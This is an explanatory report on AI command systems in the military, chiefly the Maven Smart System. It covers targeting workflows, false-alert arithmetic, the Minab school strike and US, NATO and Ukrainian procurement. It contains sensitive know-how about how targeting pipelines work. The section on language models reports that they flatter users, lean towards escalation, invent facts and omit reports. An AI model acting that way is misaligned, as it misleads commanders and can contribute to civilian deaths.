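# AI-enabled military command and control: procurement, secrecy, allied sharing and the concentration of decisions

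## What command and control is and where AI enters it

Command and control is a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The term covers a president's decision to use force, the staff work that turns the decision into a plan, the orders that carry the plan to ships, squadrons and artillery batteries, and the reports those units send back. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for half a century. They are now adopting AI command systems, software that combines military data, uses AI to interpret it or propose actions, and carries decisions to units.

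In June 2026, the US Department of War (called the Department of Defense until September 2025) launched Agent Network, which relies on AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose tools and data sources without step-by-step instructions. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that the department promised rigorous testing and oversight, but they doubt that current test methods can support broad claims about how such software will behave in the field.

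### Command as distinct from control

The US services share one definition of command and control but disagree about what each word means. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), command is the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation, and control is the authority to employ forces. An airborne radar crew that steers fighters towards a target is doing what the Air Force calls battle management, not control. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* treats control as feedback, the flow of information about events that lets a commander adjust earlier decisions. For Richard and colleagues, command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control modifies those conditions as the situation changes.

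The functional version is the most useful for tracing the role of software because it doesn't specify who or what performs each function. A program that moves a drone to a new search area when clouds close in is exercising some control, whether or not a manual provides for it.

Command is harder to hand over, because responsibility comes with it. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility, so they answer for what their subordinates do with that authority. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), similarly separates what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (deciding and leading). A program can take over some of what a commander does, but it cannot answer to a superior or a court for the result.

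### How an order reaches a battery

The chain of command is the designated line of people through whom authority and orders pass. In the United States, a statute published by GovInfo sets the top of the chain, which runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. A combatant command is a headquarters responsible for military operations in a particular region or for a particular function.

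Suppose a president decides to stop missile attacks on merchant ships from a stretch of hostile coast. The Secretary of Defense turns the decision into an order for the commander of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, passes the order on, but only as an intermediary (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2021). Central Command's staff works out which launch sites matter, which forces to use and what limits to set. The commander assigns the coast to a land commander, who passes part of the task through an artillery brigade and a battalion to a battery, a small unit with several rocket launchers. By then the president's decision has become a sector, a time window, the kinds of target to strike and a list of places to leave alone. The battery commander picks the firing positions and moves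 the launchers before the enemy can fire back. Reports of rounds fired, effects seen and ammunition left travel back up the same route, and each headquarters adjusts.

The statute fixes much less of the chain below the combatant commander. Under *10 USC 164* (OpenJurist), that commander prescribes the chain for subordinate forces, again unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise. So a president can reroute the top of the chain, and a combatant commander can shorten the part below, without new legislation.

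The Army, Navy and Air Force departments are outside this chain. According to another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer*, they organise, train and equip forces, then provide them to the combatant commands, which conduct the operations. As a result, one organisation often buys a launcher or a piece of software and another uses it in combat.

### Mission command

How much the battery commander may decide alone depends on doctrine and habit. Under mission command, the superior sets the intent and the limits, and subordinates decide how to act. The superior's main tool is the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation that should exist at the end. The U.S. Army wants it short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. In the example, the intent might be that merchant ships can use the strait without coming under fire. If the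 enemy launchers move to the next valley and the radio is dead, the battery commander can judge from the intent whether to go after them. The Army requires subordinates to depart from their orders when they cannot reach their commander, provided they stay within the intent.

The U.S. Army justifies this by arguing that war is chaotic, that no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision or could keep up with how many there are, and that the leader on the spot often understands the fight better than headquarters does. The idea goes back to Prussian reforms after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought the benefit commanders expect from constantly intervening in person was "largely illusory", because they take over other people's work and then cannot finish it.

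Mission command has never meant delegating every decision. The U.S. Army accepts tighter control where many units must act at the same moment, as in a river crossing or a helicopter assault, and looser control in a pursuit. Hepworth and colleagues record that NATO has made mission command its overarching philosophy, but they also cite research that found considerable differences in how Western forces apply it. The term can be confusing in older American documents because the U.S. Army once used it for the philosophy, a staff function and the supporting computer systems. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) describes how the Army brought back the term "command and control" to separate these meanings.

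If AI command systems let a general see what the battery sees, the battery's knowledge becomes a weaker reason for leaving the decision to it. The U.S. Air Force already reasons this way. It wants to delegate more authority because an enemy may cut its communications, but where communications work, it expects commanders to keep authority at the top headquarters in the region, and for now it prefers that arrangement. Hepworth and colleagues instead expect the volume of data to push decisions down to lower levels of command.

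### Where AI enters

Since the 1970s, militaries have used decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally takes. Early systems ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Militaries want them mostly for speed. The American colonel John Boyd described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side gains an advantage. AI now enters that loop at five points.

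**Detecting objects.** Image-recognition models pick out vehicles, aircraft, weapons and soldiers in live video, and other models search radar returns, intercepted calls or social media posts. In the example, a model might mark a shape under a camouflage net as a probable missile launcher. Misreadings are an old worry. The U.S. Marine Corps manual opens with a fictional battle in which the headquarters screen shows power lines blowing in the wind as a stream of enemy helicopters.

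**Combining data.** A single sighting is weak evidence, so software combines it with others. On Link 16, an older NATO standard, a radar or ship must first turn its raw echoes ("plots") into confirmed objects ("tracks"). It shares only the tracks and discards doubtful echoes as clutter, according to *NATO's digital arsenal* by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Newer systems pool the raw data, so three faint echoes from three sensors, each worthless alone, can together reveal an aircraft. But the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that adding noisy data without quality checks can leave commanders more confused than before.

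**Drafting plans.** Large language models, which are AI models trained on large bodies of text, can answer questions and draft documents such as briefings and reports. Wood and colleagues say only that vendors advertise this drafting ability. Richard and colleagues describe a more ambitious, hypothetical planning system that would assign supply, strike options and intelligence collection to separate agents, then merge their answers into complete courses of action. It would keep its history, so options from the first week would shape those of the third.

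**Matching weapons to targets.** Given a list of targets and each launcher's location, range and ammunition, software can rank the possible pairings and propose one. Another scenario from Richard and colleagues applies the same idea to a whole theatre of war. The system tracks which units are ready and proposes new tasks for them before the commander asks.

**Reporting results.** Software can compare images from before and after a strike and condense hundreds of unit reports into a one-page summary for the headquarters above them. Commanders there may never see details that the summary leaves out.

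Richard and colleagues argue that this shifts decisions even when no machine gives an order. An agent that selects which sources to query also determines what information the commander has to reason with, and they count that as a decision right. The argument is plausible, but they infer it from how agents work and have not tested it on military staffs.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

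Public debate about military AI has centred on autonomous weapons. The usual definition, which Hepworth and colleagues quote from the 2023 version of US directive 3000.09, is a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A decision-support system does not meet that definition by design, because a person has to act on its output before anything happens.

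The same technology can fall on either side of the line, depending on how it is used. An image-recognition model that draws a box around a launcher on an analyst's screen is decision support. A drone that has lost its radio link and uses a similar model to choose the launcher and dive at it meets the directive's test. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately because an objection to one may not apply to the other. The test does not measure how much thought the person gave the matter, so an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as the one who decided. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes such approval more likely.

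### What different countries use

The American effort is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It aims to link the sensors, forces and command systems of all the services and of key allies, and is not itself a product. Units across the US military use the Maven Smart System, an AI command system that the American company Palantir builds, and NATO has bought a separate version.

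Ukraine has its own system, Delta. According to ECFR, it connects sensors, weapons and units regardless of service or manufacturer, and Ukrainian forces use it to direct artillery and drone strikes, run air defence and evacuate the wounded. ECFR rates Delta above anything European armies have, and says that different services of one European country may run systems that barely exchange data. ECFR gives no measurements to support this rating, which appears in an essay arguing for European independence from American software. NATO governments acknowledged the problem of poor interoperability at their 2026 summit in Ankara, where they pledged to make their drones, AI models and planned "warfighting cloud" work together.

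France has invested in Artemis.IA, a national platform that its defence ministry uses to analyse large volumes of military data. The Israeli military has acknowledged a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that helps to propose targets. Journalists say a second system, Lavender, marked individuals as suspected militants. The military disputes this and calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

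Much less is publicly known about which systems Chinese units use or how well they work, because China publishes nothing like the American budget papers and audits. Chinese military writers discuss "intelligentised" warfare, and the Pentagon's yearly reports describe a Chinese concept for using networks, large data sets and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. Outsiders can also read some procurement notices.

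### Classification and the need to know

Classification is the official marking of information as secret at a given level, which restricts who may see it. The United States has three main levels, which a 2009 executive order defined by the harm disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Besides a clearance at the right level, a reader must need the particular information for an official task, which is the need-to-know rule. The battery commander may therefore see a launcher's coordinates but not the intercepted call that revealed them. Separate markings state which foreign governments may receive a document. Software that combines data makes these rules harder to apply, because a product made from a drone photograph and an intercept normally takes the higher of their two markings. Secrecy also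 limits what outsiders can know about the software itself. Wood and colleagues concede that some of their account rests on educated guesswork, and Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 26 public documents on testing, acknowledge that classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps they found.

Richard and colleagues borrow a framework that describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom and who knows what. They argue that AI agents can change all of these at once, often without anyone explicitly choosing the change. That leaves governments with three questions. Who oversees these systems when much of the evidence about them is secret? Which allies may share in the data and software, and on whose terms? And do decisions end up with the officer near the fight, one senior commander, a political leader or, in practice, the software whose recommendations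 they approve?

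## How sensor data becomes a strike order

Suppose the headquarters hunting for the launcher under the camouflage net uses the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that AI could search drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. The wider programme still produces image-recognition models, and people use the Maven Smart System to see what those models have found and act on it. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number of users at over 100,000.

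*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of how the system works. It draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and press reporting, so it is a better guide to what the software is meant to do than to what happens in a busy headquarters.

### Feeds and detections

Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports in a single store, so an analyst can go from a radar return to drone video of the same spot without changing programs. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data feeds in 2024, according to a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that people used to spend 97% of their time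 gathering the data and 3% analysing it. But Maven can't show information that isn't in its feeds. If an analyst has worked out that a launcher is a plywood decoy but recorded this in a database that Maven doesn't read, the people planning the strike won't find out.

Image-recognition models then search the video and satellite images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes on the user's screen. The models learn from labelled examples, perhaps 10,000 images for a single algorithm according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, and they do badly on scenes unlike those examples. In Ukraine they struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. American staff responded by gathering more satellite images and having technology companies retrain the models overnight (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). A model could likewise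 miss a launcher under a kind of net absent from its training examples.

A fixed site such as a barracks can also reach Maven from an existing target list, without any model having spotted it.

### Why half the alerts can be false

A model can be right about nearly every object it examines and still raise more false alerts than true ones. Here is an example with invented numbers. A stretch of coast holds 10,000 objects that might be launchers, and 100 of them really are. The model detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore finds 90 launchers, misses 10, and flags 99 of the 9,900 lorries, sheds and boats. The share of its alerts that are right is

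90 / (90 + 99) ≈ 48%

The reason is that launchers are rare. If the same model searched a depot with 100 launchers among 1,000 objects, it would wrongly flag only 9 of the other 900, and 91% of its alerts would be right. So nobody can apply an accuracy figure from one place to another without knowing how common the targets are in each.

A second sensor can filter out false alerts. Suppose radar confirms 90% of the launchers that the camera found and only 10% of the camera's false alerts. Keeping only what both sensors report leaves 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so 89% are right, though the headquarters now misses 19 launchers instead of 10. These figures hold only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, and a good metal decoy may fool both.

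### Human validation

An analyst looks at each box and accepts or rejects the label. At a North Carolina base in 2020, an AI program identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

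Confirming that an image model has correctly labelled a tank doesn't establish whether the tank is a lawful target or what priority it should have. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers developed and tested the Maven Smart System. In these exercises, soldiers practise narrowing possible targets to the lawful ones and ranking those by priority.

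Reviewers also have to keep checking each alert carefully. In the invented example, an analyst who spent one minute on each of the 189 alerts would need a little over three hours. At two seconds each, the review would take about six minutes, and many of the 99 false alerts would probably get through. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept.", and treats this as a sign that the human part of targeting is shrinking.

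### From the map to the order

The accepted launcher appears on a shared map with friendly units and other targets. Maven can adjust what each user sees to that person's role or clearance, which Probasco notes helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. If the satellite passed 40 minutes ago, the launcher may have moved from the position shown on the map. The packages that the 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine in 2022 often included the target's location, its elevation and a time stamp, which let the recipient judge whether the target was still likely to be there.

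Next, the user selects the launcher and asks what could hit it. Maven uses the target's position and the state of nearby forces to return a ranked list of options. According to CSIS, users can compare time to strike, distance and fuel, among other things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rocket battery could hit the launcher in four minutes, an armed drone in 12 and a jet in 25 after refuelling. The battery ranks first, but if its ammunition report is two hours old and it has since fired its last rockets, it can't carry out the strike. Time, distance and fuel also don't account for the danger to people living next to the launcher. The map may show those people, but someone still has to weigh the risk to them.

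Once the user has chosen a weapon, the software can send the request through the chain of command for approval and pass the target digitally to the firing unit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him giving a looser count of "six, eight, ten". Fewer transfers should mean fewer copying errors, but they also leave fewer people who might notice that something is odd. A wrong label or position now reaches the firing unit unless somebody stops it.

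It is unclear how many units issue orders this way. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*) that a platform for sharing a picture of the battlefield and one for commanding forces are "fundamentally different things". The official wanted to see how far the Pentagon would turn Maven into a platform for command. The demonstrations CSIS describes already include a user ordering a strike.

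After the rockets land, drones or satellites supply new images. Analysts judge the damage and record it in Maven, and the headquarters decides whether to strike again. Smoke can hide the damage, and analysts can mistake a burnt decoy for a burnt launcher. Even a correct damage assessment may not reveal that the strike hit the wrong target, which is a more serious error. If the model mistook a fisherman's lorry for a launcher and nobody caught it, the new images will show a destroyed vehicle where the headquarters expected one.

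### What large language models add

All of these steps can run without a large language model. Manson says in the interview with Bateman that computer vision finds the targets, while language models speed up the processes that lead to a decision. According to CSIS, Palantir's software has so far used Anthropic's Claude for this, and Anthropic and the Pentagon are now in dispute over the model.

The simplest addition lets an officer type a question in plain language, such as "Which launchers have we seen near the harbour since Monday?", and get a written answer based on the reports and detections in the system. Language models sometimes invent facts. They can also leave out a relevant report, which is harder to notice because the answer still reads well.

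Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. For the coast in the example, the output might be that launchers tend to return to one tunnel before dawn. But if 99 of the 189 detections are false, the pattern may instead reflect civilian activity, such as the working hours of a fish market.

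Batir also said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Here, given the situation and the commander's aim, the model would propose options such as striking the launchers at once, watching the tunnel for another night or blocking the road. Manson warns that such models tend to agree with the user and that several studies have found they tend towards escalation. An officer who already favours an immediate strike could easily mistake the model's agreement for an independent judgement.

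Public evidence for these uses is thin. A Palantir video from 2023 shows an analyst asking for courses of action and advancing one, but those features were only planned at the time. The most concrete wartime example comes from US Transportation Command, where staff built a tool in Maven during the Iran war. It summarised the previous 24 hours for their commander in about 15 seconds, a job that an official said had kept four or five people busy for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no independent check of the time saved, and nobody has published how often the summaries were wrong.

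### What the speed and staffing claims measure

CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. It says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the pre-Maven figure. The total doesn't isolate Maven's contribution, because it also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how many targets planners had picked before the war.

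GZERO Media (2026), relaying Manson, reports that the software could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The 5,000 figure can't be a rate of strikes. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials credit Maven with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or roughly 500 a day. Manson recalled a total of about 6,000 after ten days, or roughly 600 a day. If the 5,000 figure is right, the software's capacity probably didn't limit the campaign.

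The staffing claim comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. She and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise in June 2023. They were studying how the corps developed the software. She gives no measure of performance for either cell, explaining that details of a system still in use were not appropriate to publish. The claim also compares an exercise against practice targets with a war. The count of 20 may leave out much of the labour, since she saw company engineers working alongside the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints.

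The saving would matter even if the true ratio were 20 to 500. But both claims are about speed and staffing, and don't show how many targets were correctly identified, how many civilians died, or whether the strikes significantly weakened the enemy. CSIS nevertheless concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", though it doesn't provide measurements of either.

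### Evidence on accuracy

The few public accuracy figures are old and measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a press report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began in 2017. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, says that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true. If the second figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, the invented example shows why a fairly good detector would produce it when looking for rare objects.

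In the most useful comparison, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Nordot relays, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Nordot gives neither the number of images nor the rate of false alerts, so readers can't estimate from these figures how many alerts a headquarters should expect to be wrong. The drop in snow agrees with what Probasco heard from soldiers, who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, which is reassuring but depended on their noticing the problem.

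CSIS says that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since then, and Probasco mentions a company the programme hired to test it continuously. But there seems to be no comparable public test of the version American forces used in Iran.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes there in 2019 in a system that was not connected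 to the main targeting database. Maven received the old military label and included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

The failure was in the data and the checks on it. A better image-recognition model might not have helped, because the building was already on the target list. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours, and some at Central Command expected the software to flag stale information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources say the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-check old intelligence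 and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

These accounts all point to outdated intelligence, but don't make clear what warnings the people approving the target saw. The inquiry could settle this, but the Pentagon had not published it by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies, but the number it misses is not public.

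## How governments buy AI command systems

Palantir could add its recheck of target intelligence to Maven after Minab because the Pentagon licenses the software and the company keeps updating it while it is in use. A ministry buying a warship specifies what it must do, holds a competition, pays for years of development and tests the ship before a crew takes it to war. With command software, by contrast, officers often use an early version in exercises or even in combat and ask for changes, and the ministry works out later how to pay for it permanently.

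### From trial to permanent programme

An American system can go from experiment to permanent programme in four steps. First, a military office pays a company for a prototype, often through an "other transaction" agreement. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for government purchases, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. If soldiers find the prototype useful, the defence department buys licences for a set number of users and a set period. As more units ask for it, the department raises the contract's ceiling, the most it may order. Finally, it can make the system a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the defence budget.

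A contract's ceiling is the most the department can spend under it, but news reports often give it as the price. If a contract has a ceiling of $100 million and the department orders $12 million of licences in the first year, the company has sold $12 million of software, and the department may never order the rest. Budget requests also differ from spending. The president asks for a sum, Congress decides how much to provide, and the department spends it over one or more years.

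### What the Pentagon has agreed to pay for Maven

Google was Project Maven's first technology partner. It withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards, according to CSIS. The Maven Smart System followed in 2021 as an offshoot of the project's image-recognition work (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*).

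In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, for Project Maven's AI tools. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would bring them to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and officials told DefenseScoop they were anticipating demand.

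It is unclear how much of that ceiling is for the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop treats all of it as the system's ceiling, whereas CSIS says the Pentagon added work on the system to this contract only in autumn 2025, after the increase. Neither reports how much the Pentagon has paid. The Army also signed an agreement with Palantir in July 2025 worth up to $10 billion, but Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* says the agreement merged 75 existing contracts, so its value is a poor guide to Maven's cost.

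For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together. The Joint Fires Network is a prototype that gives planners in the Indo-Pacific a shared picture of targets and helps them plan strikes. The combined figure doesn't show Maven's share. Congress had not passed the 2027 defence budget by November 2026, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Adam Smith, the Democrat likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold total defence spending to $1 trillion, below the administration's base request of $1.1 trillion, so the sum for Maven could still change.

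### The program-of-record decision

In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Every combatant command was already using it, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted. The memo gave the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, 30 days to hand oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. It made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

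Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up CJADC2 that would address whether one manager should run the whole effort, with Maven in that manager's office.

The decision is confusing because "Maven" can mean two things. Feinberg's memo concerned the Maven Smart System, but when Palantir said in 2024 that Maven had become a program of record in 2023, it meant the wider programme at the imagery agency.

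A program of record gets its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this "as permanent a position as a program can get" in an interview with DefenseScoop. Emelia Probasco, who studied the Scarlet Dragon exercises, told the same outlet that the main purpose of making Maven a program of record was to get the services to plan for training and maintenance, which they had neglected. She doubts that Maven would have grown so quickly if this had happened earlier, because its success came from having "very little structure".

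The growth in users only weakly supports her view. The official whom Harper cites said the number had doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026, but attributed this to the war with Iran, which would have raised demand under almost any arrangement. The Pentagon's AI office had also been paying for the licences, which probably helped because a command could adopt Maven without finding the money itself.

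There seems to be no public confirmation that Maven became a program of record on time. On 22 September, Harper still described the change as one Feinberg had ordered for the end of the fiscal year. A month later, Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps had extended accounts to authorised staff at every level from 1 October, but didn't say whether Maven had become a program of record. The Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately tell her what the contract behind the expansion was worth. Stopgap budgets usually hold spending near the previous year's level and block new programmes, so Maven could become a program of record before it gets the funding.

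### What auditors found in 2025

Feinberg's wish for one manager and one main platform makes more sense in light of GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025. GAO interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands and found that, six years after launching the effort now called CJADC2, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment or measure progress. Officials at several commands couldn't explain how their own projects contributed to the effort. Central Command and European Command each had its own system for sharing information with allies.

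The Pentagon had also changed its goal. It first promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw this as unrealistic and unhelpful. By October 2024 the team coordinating CJADC2 had replaced the slogan with 12 functions that systems should perform, such as tracking targets over time and generating courses of action. GAO considered this an improvement, but a command can't tell from a list of functions which project to fund or whether it is working.

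Successful units had trouble passing on what they had learned. Officials at the 18th Airborne Corps said that others would struggle to copy their approach because nobody had written formal guidelines for it. The team coordinating CJADC2 told the auditors that some of the biggest obstacles, including classification rules, were outside its control, and officials didn't know of anyone working on them.

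The organisations using the software reported most of the benefits described in the GAO audit. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one series of experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during an operation, and officials thought advanced AI could eventually raise that to 5,000. GAO doesn't give the counts behind the tenfold claim, and the 5,000 figure was a forecast, so although both may be right, they are a weak basis for deciding how much to spend.

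GAO recommended an investment framework, a way to share lessons, and a department-wide effort to identify and fix the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two but only partly accepted the framework, because it expected its existing process for managing related programmes to serve the same purpose. In July 2026, GAO still listed all three as open, meaning it had not confirmed enough action to close them. Feinberg's plan might satisfy part of the framework recommendation if it sets measurable goals.

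### NATO's purchase

NATO bought its version of Maven much faster than usual. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement from the alliance's technology agency, says the purchase took six months, from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system on 25 March 2025. NATO could move quickly partly because American commands already used the product.

Neither NATO nor Palantir has disclosed the price of NATO's Palantir battlefield AI. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) cites a Euronews report of a €480 million tender. The number matches Palantir's American contract of May 2024, so someone may have confused the two deals.

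Getting the system into use took longer. NATO first used it in an exercise in May 2025. In August, more than 100 people attended training at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway. There, an officer leading the rollout called the next big exercise, held months after NATO bought the software, the "first real test" of the technology (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025).

By March 2026 the system was running at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and a joint command in the Netherlands, and it was due to reach another joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, by the end of May. In Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*, Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what the system could do. In June, about 15 months after buying the system, NATO announced that it was fully ready. Germany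 and France had not adopted it for their own forces, according to a Reuters report relayed in TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

### The Army's two prototypes

The US Army is buying another system, Next Generation Command and Control, for its divisions and corps. It combines applications, a shared data store, computers, and the radios and satellite links that connect them. By August 2025 the Army had signed prototype agreements with Anduril and Lockheed Martin. It is trying Anduril's software in the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed's in the 25th. Its call for proposals stays open for two years, so other companies can still offer parts of the system.

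The 4th Infantry Division tested the system every month from August 2025 to March 2026, ahead of a larger trial in summer 2026. After one event early in 2026, Army evaluators judged the communications links resilient but noted that soldiers had not pushed them to full capacity. They planned later tests with poor or broken connections, which are important because a rocket battery's radio may fail. Since May 2024, the Army has twice revised its description of what the system should do, partly in response to tests.

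GAO broadly approved of this flexibility. But the Army wanted to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, and GAO criticized it for having no schedule showing which units would receive the system after 2027 and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. The Army accepted both criticisms. Officials had argued that an estimate would be better once they had learned from the prototypes. Waiting is reasonable for a detailed estimate, but even a wide range would help Congress decide whether the plan is affordable.

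The known figures suggest it will be expensive. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for 2026, with only $355 million for applications and data and the other 89% for computers, radios and other equipment. Officials say equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs more than $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, not counting the corps, though the true cost will depend on the type of division.

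In October 2026 Anduril announced an award for the system with a ceiling of $1.8 billion. GAO had asked the Army to provide its first lifetime cost estimate with the 2028 budget request, which would normally reach Congress in early 2027. So the Army probably made the award before Congress had the estimate.

### How Ukraine developed Delta

Ukraine's Delta system began outside the state's normal buying process. Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who started flying drones for the army after Russia's attack in 2014, built an early version to put sightings on a shared map. The defence ministry later took over development. Units were already using Delta in combat when the government formally approved it for the armed forces in February 2023, about a year into the full-scale invasion.

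Like Ukraine's Delta, Maven spread before its permanent status was settled, but a company owns its underlying product. Ukraine brought Delta's development into the state. That should make the software easier to change without negotiating with a supplier, although the state has to find and keep the engineers. A volunteer project may also be harder to reproduce in a country at peace, where soldiers have fewer urgent reasons to try unfinished software.

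### Which checks the faster route shortens

Buying in small steps lets soldiers influence software before it is finished. Officials at the 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that they developed 62 updates in ten months of one deployment. A conventional programme that fixed its requirements years in advance would struggle to update software that quickly, and might deliver a system suited to an earlier stage of the war.

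Written requirements let a buyer determine whether a product failed or was never supposed to do the job. Before Minab, some at Central Command had assumed that Maven was supposed to flag stale intelligence. A clear requirement could have settled whether it was, and testers could then have checked whether it did.

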